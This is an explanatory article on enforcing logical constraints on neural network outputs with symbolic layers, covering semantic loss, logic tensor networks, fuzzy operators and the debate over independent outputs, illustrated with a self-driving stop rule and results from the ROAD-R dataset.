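# Enforcing logical constraints on neural network outputs with symbolic layers

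## What a symbolic constraint on a neural network is

A symbolic constraint on a neural network is a statement in a formal language, such as a logical formula or a grammar, that the network's output must satisfy. A network trained on examples that all follow a rule can still produce outputs that break it. If engineers know the rule beforehand, they can write it as a constraint and add a symbolic layer, a component that applies the constraint to the network's output. The layer may work during training, at output time, or both. This research is part of neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit logic.

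Demand for such constraints comes mostly from tasks in which a single error invalidates the answer. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, give the example of a clinical system that recommends drug combinations and must never pair two drugs with a known contraindication. One such pair invalidates the recommendation, however accurate the system is on average.

### Why a network's labels can contradict one another

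A classifier is a network that assigns labels to an input, such as a photograph. For each label, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the label applies. A threshold, often 0.5, turns that number into a yes or a no. An input can have several labels at once. For example, the same vehicle can be labelled as a bus, as braking and as being at a junction. Ordinary training scores each output only against the correct answer for its own label, and nothing in this setup enforces a relationship between the outputs.

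In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often the labels clash as a result. ROAD-R is a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, with boxes drawn around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers added 243 constraints, most of them as simple as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". Of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of the 41 labels, fewer than five million satisfy all the constraints.

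They then ran six detectors that were among the best of the time. At every threshold they plotted, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one constraint, and every detector sometimes labelled a single traffic light both red and green. One of the most accurate detectors broke constraints more often than the least accurate one. However, many of the violations may be missing labels, which are less alarming than a light labelled both red and green. Two of the constraints require every box to have an agent label and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks both, and the typical prediction broke about two constraints.

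More training data would not remove the whole problem. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) examines networks whose outputs are independent once the input is fixed, so that the probability of two labels together is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose glare makes it impossible to tell whether a light is red or green. The network should give each colour a probability of 0.5 and rule out both lamps being lit or neither. Two independent outputs of 0.5 instead give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both lamps being lit, and another 0.25 to neither. The probability of both can be zero only if one of the outputs is zero, and the image doesn't justify that certainty. Designers accept this limitation because a network with *n* labels then needs only *n* numbers, whereas choosing the probability of every combination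 freely needs one number for each of 2ⁿ combinations.

A designer can avoid this clash by giving the colours a single shared output that can take only one colour at a time. This does not work for the constraint "whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist", because it links labels of different kinds.

Newer, stronger models than the ROAD-R detectors contradict themselves less, though unevenly. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) had current vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, move through photographed rooms and then answer linked questions. The six proprietary models almost never contradicted their own estimates when they had to estimate two distances and also say which was larger. Other questions asked what lies to one side of a person who stands at one object and faces another. Each was paired with a question that swapped the two objects, so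 the correct answers were mirror images. The same six models gave incompatible answers to these pairs in 10% to 37% of cases. No constraint failed where all the answers involved were correct, as expected if the constraints are sound. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can also be wrong consistently, so agreement proves much less.

### Formulas, assignments and satisfaction

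A car's neural network might receive a camera image and have three outputs: pedestrian, red light and stop. The constraint is "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in its example about driving. For one image, the network outputs 0.8 for pedestrian, 0.1 for red light and 0.4 for stop.

Propositional logic is the simplest formal language for such a rule. It has variables, each of which is either true or false, and a few connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (which includes "both") and → for "if ... then". The constraint becomes

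(pedestrian ∨ red light) → stop

An assignment sets each variable to true or false. Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true, and violates the formula otherwise. An "if ... then" formula is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Here, that happens when there is a pedestrian, a red light or both, but no stop.

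If the three outputs are independent, the probability of an assignment is a product of three numbers. For "pedestrian, no red light, go" it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.432. The full list is short enough to print:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Probability | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.032 | satisfied |
| yes | yes | no | 0.048 | violated |
| yes | no | yes | 0.288 | satisfied |
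| yes | no | no | 0.432 | violated |
| no | yes | yes | 0.008 | satisfied |
| no | yes | no | 0.012 | violated |
| no | no | yes | 0.072 | satisfied |
| no | no | no | 0.108 | satisfied |

Rounding each output at 0.5 gives yes for pedestrian, no for red light and no for stop, so the car detects a pedestrian and drives on. Choosing the most probable of the eight possible assignments would give the same result, so the rounding did not cause the violation.

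This prediction violates the formula, but the formula does not identify which output is wrong. Changing either stop to yes or pedestrian to no would satisfy it, but if there is someone in the road, only changing stop to yes is safe. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that a constraint specifies which worlds are possible, not which one is correct. In this example the safe repair is more probable (0.288 against 0.108), but with other network outputs the dangerous one could be.

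The formula is a one-way rule. It requires a stop when there is a pedestrian or a red light, but also permits one when there is neither. The formal version that Marconato and colleagues use is an "if and only if", which forbids stopping when there is neither. The one-way rule can also be written as (¬pedestrian ∨ stop) ∧ (¬red light ∨ stop), a form many solvers expect, with "or" brackets joined by "and". Each of the 243 ROAD-R constraints is one such bracket.

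### Where a constraint acts, how strictly and in what language

A constraint that forbids "pedestrian, no red light, go" can be applied at different stages. Two well-known methods apply it during training. Semantic loss adds a penalty that grows as the network puts less probability on satisfying assignments. Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the network to raise the formula's degree of truth. Other methods act on the final output, through a layer that gives every violating assignment zero probability or moves the prediction to a satisfying one. Language models produce text one token, or piece of text, at a time, so a constraint can be applied at each step. Grammar-constrained decoding does this with a token mask, which sets to zero the probability of every next token that cannot lead to a permitted text. For an agent that chooses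 actions, a shield blocks or replaces any action that would break a safety constraint according to a formal model.

Whether a constraint is soft or hard is a separate decision. Training encourages a network to satisfy a soft constraint, but individual outputs may still violate it, whereas no output can violate a hard constraint. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of the probability of violating outputs, which a soft constraint lowers and a hard constraint makes provably zero. A soft constraint might teach the car's network to output 0.7 for stop on images like the one above, but the next image could still produce 0.4.

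The ROAD-R experiments show that a network's satisfaction rate, the share of its outputs that make the constraint true, can rise sharply while its accuracy barely changes. When Giunchiglia and colleagues added the constraints to the training objective, accuracy usually rose a little, but the number of violating predictions never fell significantly. When they instead corrected each finished prediction with a solver, the method guaranteed that no violations remained. Changing as few labels as possible made every detector slightly less accurate, while a correction that took into account how reliable each label usually was did not lower accuracy. One detector, which had broken constraints in at least 92% of its predictions, scored 30.78 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy before correction. It scored 30.56 after the first kind of correction and 30.78 after the second.

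Most methods apply soft constraints during training and hard constraints at output time, but logic tensor networks are an exception. They use the formula at output time as well, yet Marconato and colleagues point out that they may still return an inconsistent prediction. Some guarantees also hold only up to a margin. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an output step by step until it meets a set of equations and inequalities to within a chosen tolerance, and the proof that it succeeds assumes that the constraints are suitably regular. If the formula is mistaken, a hard constraint prevents the system from ever giving a correct answer that the formula excludes, whereas a soft constraint biases training in a way that good data may outweigh.

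The remaining decision is which language to write the constraints in. Propositional logic suits a fixed list of yes-or-no labels. First-order logic adds objects and the words "every" and "some", so that one formula can cover all the traffic lights in a scene, however many there are. Arithmetic constraints set limits on quantities, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Grammars describe permitted texts, and temporal logics describe permitted sequences of actions. A richer language can express more rules, but they are usually harder to enforce. The constraints in ROAD-R are among the easier ones to enforce. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) criticises them as very simple, mostly statements that one label excludes or implies another.

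Giunchiglia and colleagues included in ROAD-R only constraints that every human annotation in the dataset satisfied. They left out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians often cross elsewhere, and a detector forced to satisfy it would misreport what is in front of the car. The ROAD-R constraints describe what a possible scene looks like. "If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" is partly a different kind of rule, because it prescribes what the car should do.

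### Enforcing, verifying and measuring

People may say that a network "satisfies" a constraint for different reasons. The strongest is that the constraint is enforced on every output. Konathala and colleagues call a model compliant if, for every possible input, the assignment it produces satisfies the constraints. A hard output layer achieves this whatever the input, because it checks or reshapes the answer itself.

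Verification tries to prove properties of a network without changing it. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) use a rule similar to the car example, "if there is a red light or a car in front, brake". They start from one dashcam image and consider every image that differs from it by at most a small amount, measured per pixel or in total. They then compute a lower bound on the probability that the constraint holds across all these images. If the bound stays above 0.5, the original image passes. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test can do, but only inputs close to a chosen image. A pass is reliable, but because the bound is approximate, an image may fail only because the bound was too loose.

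Measurement is the weakest of these and by far the most common. Researchers run the network on test data and count how often its outputs satisfy the constraint. For ROAD-R, *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reports the proportion of frame predictions with no violation. Such a figure describes the network's behavior on the test data and supports forecasts only about similar data. Even a high satisfaction rate can mean frequent violations. A car that makes ten predictions a second with a satisfaction rate of 99% breaks its constraint about once every ten seconds.

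Even an enforced constraint applies only to the network's outputs. Suppose a child steps into the road and the network outputs pedestrian 0.1, red light 0.1 and stop 0.2. Rounded, this is "no pedestrian, no red light, go". The formula is true under that assignment, so a hard output layer would allow it, and the car would hit the child even though the constraint was satisfied. The constraint only relates the three outputs to one another. Whether the "pedestrian" output responds to actual pedestrians is a matter of symbol grounding, the link between a symbol and what it is supposed to name, and no formula over the outputs can guarantee that link. The formula also leaves out the purpose of the rule, so a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it too. The methods that follow therefore all raise the question of whether a guarantee about a formula amounts to a guarantee about behaviour,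 which matters more the stricter the guarantee is.

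## Semantic loss: penalising the probability of breaking a constraint

Semantic loss adds a constraint to training. A loss is a number that is large when a network's outputs are bad, and training changes the network in small steps to reduce it. The usual loss compares each output with its correct label. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) added a second loss, computed without labels from the outputs and a formula that states the constraint.

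### Computing the loss for one image

Treat each output as the chance that a biased coin lands on "true", and toss one coin for each variable. The tosses produce an assignment, which either satisfies the constraint or violates it. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it satisfies the constraint:

L(α, p) = −log Σ P(x), summed over every assignment x that satisfies α

Here α is the constraint and p is the list of outputs. P(x) is the product of pᵢ for each variable that x makes true and 1 − pᵢ for each variable that x makes false. The sum is a weighted model count, and a later section covers how much computation it takes for large formulas.

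In the car example, the network outputs 0.8 for pedestrian, 0.1 for red light and 0.4 for stop, and the constraint is "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". The probability that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in that case the constraint holds whatever the car does. The probability that there is at least one of them is 0.82, and the car then has to stop, which has probability 0.4. The probability of satisfying the constraint is therefore 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.508, and the loss is −ln 0.508, or about 0.68. The loss is zero when the constraint is certain to hold, and it grows without limit as the probability of satisfying the constraint approaches zero.

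Training reduces the loss by moving every output that affects it. Raising stop by 0.01 increases the probability of satisfaction by 0.0082, and lowering pedestrian by 0.01 increases it by 0.0054. The loss therefore pushes the network towards stopping more and, less strongly, towards detecting fewer pedestrians. The second effect can lead to vacuous satisfaction, where the rule holds only because its "if" part is never true.

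Labels can counteract that push, because Xu and colleagues add semantic loss to the usual loss instead of replacing it:

total loss = usual loss + w × semantic loss

The weight w sets how much the constraint counts. If the image is labelled "pedestrian", the usual loss pushes the pedestrian output up, and at these output values that push is stronger than the semantic loss's downward push for any w below about 1.2. On an unlabelled image, nothing opposes the downward push. Xu and colleagues tuned w on separate validation data and settled on values from 0.005 to 0.5, depending on the task.

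In addition, the loss measures how likely an assignment sampled from the network's output probabilities is to satisfy the constraint, whereas a user normally sees the rounded prediction. In the car example, this likelihood is slightly above one half, yet the rounded prediction violates the constraint.

### Why the loss has this form

Many other penalties would also shrink as the outputs approached a satisfying assignment. Xu and colleagues justify theirs by listing properties, or axioms, that a penalty for breaking a logical formula should have, and proving that only one function has them all.

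Monotonicity requires that a stricter constraint never has a smaller loss. Suppose the car must stop if *and only if* there is a pedestrian or a red light. The "only if" rules out one more assignment, stopping when there is neither, so the probability of satisfaction falls from 0.508 to 0.436 and the loss rises from 0.68 to 0.83.

Equivalent formulas therefore have equal losses. If two formulas are true under exactly the same assignments, each implies the other, so neither loss can be larger. An engineer can rewrite the car's rule in the form a solver expects without changing training. Methods that replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth generally lack this property. When Xu and colleagues tried such a method on the constraint "exactly one of these outputs is true", one way of writing it produced a constant value and another produced values within 0.01 of that constant.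 Neither gave the network anything to learn from.

The identity axiom requires the loss to be zero when every output is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula is true only for that assignment. Together with monotonicity, this means that any outputs of exactly 0 or 1 that satisfy the constraint have zero loss, even if they are incorrect.

A single label is the simplest kind of constraint, and its semantic loss equals the usual loss for that label. This property is called label correspondence. If the whole constraint is "stop", for example, both losses are −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

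The uniqueness theorem states that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant multiple, that satisfies all the axioms. The proof relies mainly on two further axioms. The first requires that losses add when constraints have no variables in common. The second requires that, for some fixed K, if two formulas cannot both be true, the value of K^(−L) for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate values, where L is the loss. These values then obey the rules of probability. Any formula is equivalent to its satisfying assignments joined by "or", and no two assignments can hold at once, so its probability is the sum in the definition.

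These two axioms come close to assuming the theorem's result. Anyone who accepts them has already agreed that the loss is the logarithm of a probability and that the outputs are independent. The independence assumption later became the main point of dispute.

### The experiments of 2018

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on two tasks where a valid answer is hard to produce by chance. In the first, a small network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections removed at random. The network had one output for each connection, and the constraint required the chosen connections to form a single path between those two points. The dataset had 1,600 examples, a fifth of which were used for testing.

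The second task used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The network had to predict how a person ranked four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of a kind of sushi and a position in the ranking. Only 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments to these outputs are valid rankings.

| Share of test results (%) | Paths, usual loss | Paths, with semantic loss | Sushi, usual loss | Sushi, with semantic loss |
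|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that satisfy the constraint | 6.99 | 69.89 | 2.72 | 55.28 |
| Predictions that are entirely correct | 5.62 | 28.51 | 1.01 | 13.59 |
| Single labels that are correct | 85.91 | 83.14 | 75.78 | 72.43 |

The networks trained in the usual way got most single labels right but hardly ever produced a valid answer, since one wrong connection is enough to break a path. Semantic loss made valid answers about ten times as common on the grid and twenty times as common on the rankings. It slightly reduced accuracy on single labels, because the network no longer treated each label as a separate question.

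However, nearly a third of the paths and almost half of the rankings still broke the constraint. The loss acted only during training, and nothing checked the outputs afterwards. Satisfying the constraint also did not guarantee a correct answer, as about 41% of all path predictions were valid paths but not the right one.

The third set of experiments used a much easier constraint to reduce the number of labels needed. The constraint was that each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, belongs to exactly one of ten classes. Xu and colleagues gave a network labels for only 100 images and left the others unlabelled. Semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With labels for all the images, it raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%. On a dataset of clothing photographs, semantic loss improved accuracy by 17 percentage points with 100 labels but brought no gain with a full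 set.

Semantic loss helps when labels are scarce because it pushes the network towards a confident choice of digit for each unlabelled image. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to "3" and 0.5 to "8". The loss treats the two outputs as independent, so the probability that exactly one is true is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At 0.99 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.02. The constraint does not indicate which digit is correct, but the few labels help to steer the choice. With a full set of labels, the network is already confident and almost always right, so semantic loss has little further effect.

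Xu and colleagues got nine tenths of this improvement without a logical formula. When they trained the network with a standard penalty on uncertainty instead, it reached 96.27% with 100 labels. The advantage of semantic loss is that it extends to constraints such as paths and rankings, for which they knew of no straightforward version of the uncertainty penalty.

### The dispute over independence

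Pushing the network to decide helps when every image shows one digit, but it can do harm when the image is ambiguous, as with the traffic light obscured by glare. Van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2024 that this harm comes from treating the outputs as independent, and worked out which solutions training leads to under that assumption.

When the network's outputs are independent, the probability that both lights are on is zero only if the probability for one of them is zero. Training on semantic loss alone therefore pushes one of these probabilities towards zero, even if the image gives no reason to choose between the lights.

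Their main theorem extends this to every formula. Independent outputs reach zero loss only when some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed values make the formula true whatever the other outputs are. For the car's rule, either stopping must be certain, or the absence of both a pedestrian and a red light must be. Suppose a dark shape has an even chance of being a person. A sensible belief would give equal probability to "pedestrian, stop" and "no pedestrian, go", both of which satisfy the rule. Independent outputs cannot express that belief. To bring the loss to zero, the network must become certain that the car should stop or certain that nobody is there, and the loss is the same for both.

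Semantic loss can also be hard to optimise. If the constraint is "exactly one of the two lights is on", there are two zero-loss solutions, red alone and green alone. Any gradual change from one to the other has to pass through outputs with a higher loss, so a network that starts moving towards the wrong one may stay there. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, and so free of such barriers, only when the constraint fixes certain variables and leaves the rest alone, as an ordinary label does. The proof concerns the network's outputs rather than the weights that training adjusts, so it does not establish how often real networks get stuck.

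Rewarding uncertainty does not overcome the limitations of independent outputs. Adding such a reward to the traffic-light loss made the network no better at expressing the choice between the lights. With a strong enough reward, the network converged to outputs that gave the forbidden combination a probability of 0.023. With the same reward, a network with a separate output for each combination could spread probability over several options, but only if the reward's weight was chosen carefully.

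One defence of independence is that the forbidden assignments can be removed afterwards. If both lights have an output of 0.5, discarding "both on" and rescaling the rest gives each permitted combination a probability of one third, which is a reasonable expression of ignorance. Van Krieken and colleagues accept the arithmetic but point out that these outputs do not minimise semantic loss, so training on the loss moves the network away from them.

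Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attributed the bias to missing negative examples instead. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained two independent networks, one for each light, using only labels for whether a pair of digits obeyed the rule "not both on". Their loss rewarded a high probability of satisfaction for pairs that obeyed the rule and a low one for pairs that broke it. The networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When the researchers left out the rule-breaking pairs, the networks classified both lights as off for every image, even when both were on. Faronius and Dos Martires concluded that the earlier paper had studied a truncated form of semantic loss.

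This reply is only partly convincing. The definition that Xu and colleagues published has no term for negative examples, and many applications have no such examples. In MNIST, for example, no image belongs to two classes. Faronius and Dos Martires are more convincing when they point out that semantic loss is usually combined with a loss on labelled data. A proof about what minimises semantic loss alone does not establish what a network learns from both.

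Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, responded with a task that has examples of both kinds but where training can still go wrong. The network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether they differ. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still gets every answer right. All 20 training runs solved the task, but 11 had learned the swapped digits. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that fits the constraint and the labels.

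The data don't determine which reading is correct, so when the two digits differ, the network should give probability 0.5 to "0 then 1" and 0.5 to "1 then 0". Independent outputs of 0.5 would instead give each of the four combinations probability 0.25, which reduces the answer to a guess. The paper proves that independent outputs can represent uncertainty between competing readings only in rare cases, essentially when the labels fully determine some variables and carry no information about the others.

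The same experiments suggest that giving up independence is not enough to prevent overconfidence. A network with one output for each pair of digits was still badly overconfident when trained with semantic loss, with confidence and accuracy differing by about 45 percentage points on average. A different loss, which spreads probability evenly over the permitted combinations, cut the gap to about 7 points. But no combination of network and loss was best on both this task and the traffic-light task of Faronius and Dos Martires. On the traffic-light task, the pairwise network trained with the second loss identified only 76% of the digits correctly, while independent outputs with semantic loss identified 99.9%.

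Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe independence as a modelling choice. Some neuro-symbolic systems represent direct dependencies between variables, and others start from independent random choices but use rules to build dependent concepts from them. The objection therefore applies only to systems whose designers impose independence, which include semantic loss as Xu and colleagues defined it. Van Krieken and colleagues add that most practical systems also impose independence, because researchers usually test them on benchmarks with fixed rules and do not add the variables needed to express dependence.

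### Recent results and language models

Semantic loss is still a standard way to apply a soft constraint. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models translate written descriptions of 18 tasks into formulas, then used the formulas both in semantic loss and in a hard output layer. A network trained with semantic loss outputs its most probable assignment, even if it violates the formula. With the hard layer, every prediction satisfied the correct constraint when the formula was usable and came from a detailed description. This held even in the few cases where the formula differed from the correct one.

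Marra and colleagues suggest using penalties as a fast, approximate guide during training and stricter methods at output time. In one of their examples, a system for designing proteins is trained with an approximation that predicts each part of the protein from the rest, so it can learn from proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. An exact solver then produces the final design.

Language models need an approximation for a more basic reason. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the simple product in the definition of semantic loss no longer applies. Adding up the probabilities of the permitted texts one by one is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

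In 2023 Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck proposed a pseudo-semantic loss for models that generate their output piece by piece. It replaces the probability of a whole sequence with a product of the probabilities of each element given all the others. Van Krieken and colleagues count it among the methods that can work without assuming independent outputs and that were significantly more accurate than methods that rely on this assumption. Because the product is an approximation, the computed probability of satisfying the constraint can differ from the true one. The loss is still a penalty, so the constraint remains soft.

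Fine-tuning a language model on correct answers is simpler, but the model may learn the form of an answer without learning to satisfy the constraints. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested this on problems about running electricity grids. Fine-tuning made the models' responses well formed more often and brought their numbers closer to the correct ones, but the rate at which they satisfied the constraints stayed at about 55% to 60%. The rate was no higher on harder versions, in which part of the grid had failed.

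## Logic tensor networks: training with graded truth values

Logic tensor networks (LTNs) train on a rule's degree of truth instead of its probability. They accept first-order rules, so a single rule about traffic lights can cover every light, whereas semantic loss works on a fixed list of yes-or-no outputs and an engineer has to write the rule once for each light. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced LTNs in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) described the method in full in a longer paper with the same title, which later applications build on.

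### Turning a formula into a number

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez called their language Real Logic because every symbol stands for something made of real numbers. A constant, which names one object, becomes a vector (a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image). A predicate, which states a property or relation, becomes a function, usually a neural network, that takes the vectors of one or more objects and returns a truth value from 0 to 1. For example, Pedestrian(x) is the network's pedestrian output for image x, and Friend(x, y) takes the vectors of two people.

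"And", "or", "not" and "if ... then" become fuzzy operators, which do arithmetic on truth values. Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product operators:

- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these formulas give the same results as ordinary logic. In the car example, the outputs are 0.8 for pedestrian, 0.1 for red light and 0.4 for stop. "Pedestrian or red light" has the truth value 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.82, and the whole rule has 1 − 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.508. This equals the probability computed for semantic loss. The two agree here because each variable occurs only once in the formula.

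An LTN combines the truth values of all its formulas into one score, and its loss is 1 minus that score. The labels are also written as formulas, such as "every image in the list of labelled pedestrians is a pedestrian". Semantic loss is added to the usual loss with its own weight, whereas training a basic LTN trades off the labels against the rules within a single score.

### "Every" and "some" as averages

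In Real Logic a variable stands for a finite list of objects, such as the images in the current training batch. If the formula has truth values a₁ to aₙ for the objects on the list, then

for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

there exists: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢ^p )^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, its minimum value, both formulas are plain averages. As p grows, "for all" approaches the lowest truth value on the list and "there exists" approaches the highest.

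Suppose the car's rule has truth values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1 on three images. In the third, the network outputs 0.9 for pedestrian and 0 for both red light and stop, so the car detects a pedestrian but doesn't stop.

| Strictness | "The rule holds for all three images" |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.667 |
| p = 2 | 0.479 |
| p = 10 | 0.194 |
| Limit as p grows | 0.1 |

A single exception lowers the score less when the list is longer. If the rule is completely true on 99 images and completely false on one, the score is 0.99 at p = 1, 0.90 at p = 2 and 0.37 at p = 10.

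A designer could avoid this by using the minimum, but training would then adjust the network for only one image at a time. Multiplying the truth values doesn't work well either, because 100 images at 0.99 each would score only 0.37. Badreddine and colleagues also advise against training that concentrates on outliers, since the network then generalises poorly and tends to get stuck. They used p = 2 to train a network to classify crabs by colour and sex, then the stricter p = 5 to check whether it had learned that a blue crab is not orange.

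"There exists" has a similar conflict between what the words mean and what trains well. In another experiment, the network was trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sums. The rule was that there exist two digits with the given sum such that the first image shows one and the second shows the other. For a sum of 3, there are four candidate pairs: 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, 2 and 1. A network that classifies both images correctly and with full confidence gives one pair a truth value of 1 and the others 0, so its score is only 0.25 at p = 1, compared with 0.79 at p = 6.

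But a high p at the start of training favours whichever pair the untrained network happens to score highest. In the two-digit version, even starting at p = 2 gave poor results, and raising p gradually from 1 to 6 was the most promising approach. The trained LTN was about as accurate as DeepProbLog, which uses exact probabilities. However, about one run in five got stuck at the start, and the published averages cover only the best 10 of 15 runs for each method.

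### The same rule in two wordings

"If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" means the same as "if there is a pedestrian, stop, and if there is a red light, stop", but the product operators give the two wordings different scores. The first scores 0.508. In the second, the pedestrian half scores 0.52 and the red-light half 0.94, which gives 0.52 × 0.94 = 0.489. Semantic loss does not depend on the wording and uses 0.508 for both.

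The scores differ because "stop" occurs twice in the longer version, and multiplication treats the two occurrences as if they were independent. The gap is small here but can be much larger. For example, joining the first wording to a copy of itself with "and" adds no information but cuts the score from 0.508 to 0.258.

Two other families of operators are common. The Gödel operators use the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and max(1 − a, b) for "if a then b". The Łukasiewicz operators add truth values and keep the result between 0 and 1. They use max(a + b − 1, 0) for "and", min(a + b, 1) for "or" and min(1 − a + b, 1) for "if a then b".

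| Operators | One "if" with "or" | Two "ifs" joined by "and" | "Pedestrian or not pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.508 | 0.489 | 0.84 |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Only the Gödel operators give both wordings the same score. Badreddine and colleagues note that the minimum and maximum are the only such pair of operators that distribute over each other, as "and" and "or" do in ordinary logic. But the Gödel operators can give "There is a pedestrian or there is not" a truth value below 1, even though it is true of any image. Only the Łukasiewicz operators always give it a truth value of 1.

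Whether a rule uses a condition or a restricted list also affects its score. Suppose that only the second and third of three objects meet a rule's condition, and that the rule's conclusion has truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three objects. Under the wording "for every object, if it meets the condition, then the conclusion holds", the first object scores 1 because it doesn't meet the condition, and the plain average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.833. If "every" ranges only over the objects that meet the condition, the average is 0.75, even though the two wordings are equivalent in classical logic. On a road with few pedestrians or red lights, the first wording would keep the car's score close to 1 almost regardless of when it brakes.

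### Which outputs the operators push

Training follows the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when an output changes slightly. For the first wording of the car's rule, the three families push the outputs in quite different ways:

| Change in score per unit of change | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.54 | −0.12 | +0.82 |
| Gödel | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Łukasiewicz | −1 | −1 | +1 |

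With the Gödel operators, only one output receives a gradient. Here it is the stop output, as intended, but if stop were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the score would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and would depend only on the pedestrian output. Training on the rule would then teach the network to miss the pedestrian and would do nothing to make the car stop.

The Łukasiewicz operators give all three outputs gradients of equal size, but these gradients are zero over large ranges. Once the truth value of "stop" is higher than that of "pedestrian or red light", the rule counts as completely true and the gradient is zero. The gradient can also be zero when rules are far from satisfied. Ten rules with a truth value of 0.8 each, joined by "and", score 0, and a small improvement in any of them leaves the total at 0, so the gradient doesn't indicate what to change.

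The product operators lose their gradient only in extreme cases, such as when both parts of an "and" are exactly 0. The averages' gradients can instead become extremely large when "for all" is almost perfectly true. Badreddine and colleagues fix both problems by shifting truth values slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying the operators.

The choice among the three families significantly affected accuracy in a related system that applies fuzzy operators to rules about sequences. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise images when the only label was whether a whole sequence obeyed a rule, such as "if A occurs, B must follow". Overall, their fuzzy approach performed about as well as a leading method based on exact probabilities, and it coped better with long sequences and complex rules.

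### Contradictory rules and missing guarantees

Graded truth allows an LTN to learn from rules that have exceptions. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez illustrated this with 14 people, some of whom smoke and some of whom are friends. Their rules included "friends of smokers smoke" and "everyone has a friend". One person in the data smokes and has a friend who does not, so the facts and rules cannot all be true in classical logic. An LTN searches for truth values that satisfy them as far as possible, and it can also estimate missing facts, such as whether someone has cancer.

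First-order rules also take little compute to evaluate. The truth value of a formula follows directly from the truth values of its parts, so there is no need to add up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments.

Designers who use logic tensor networks give up any guarantee that an individual output will satisfy the rules. A rule that begins "for all images" covers only the training images. In the version by Badreddine and colleagues, the trained network alone produces each prediction. A user can compute a rule's truth value for a new image, but this does not change the output.

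A high truth value on a particular image does not guarantee that the prediction satisfies the rule either. If the network outputs 0.51 for pedestrian, 0 for red light and 0.49 for stop, the car's rule scores 0.74 with the product operators and 0.98 with the Łukasiewicz ones. Rounding the outputs gives "pedestrian, no red light, go", which violates the rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) proposes a logic in which every value of the loss has a logical meaning, not only the extremes. That would make a score such as 0.74 easier to interpret, but the prediction would still break the rule.

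The same limitation affects reasoning with LTNs. To test whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, Badreddine and colleagues search for a counterexample, which is a setting of the network in which the rules reach a chosen degree of truth but the conclusion does not. If they find none, they assume that the conclusion follows. This is weaker than a proof because the search moves in small steps along the gradient and can miss a counterexample.

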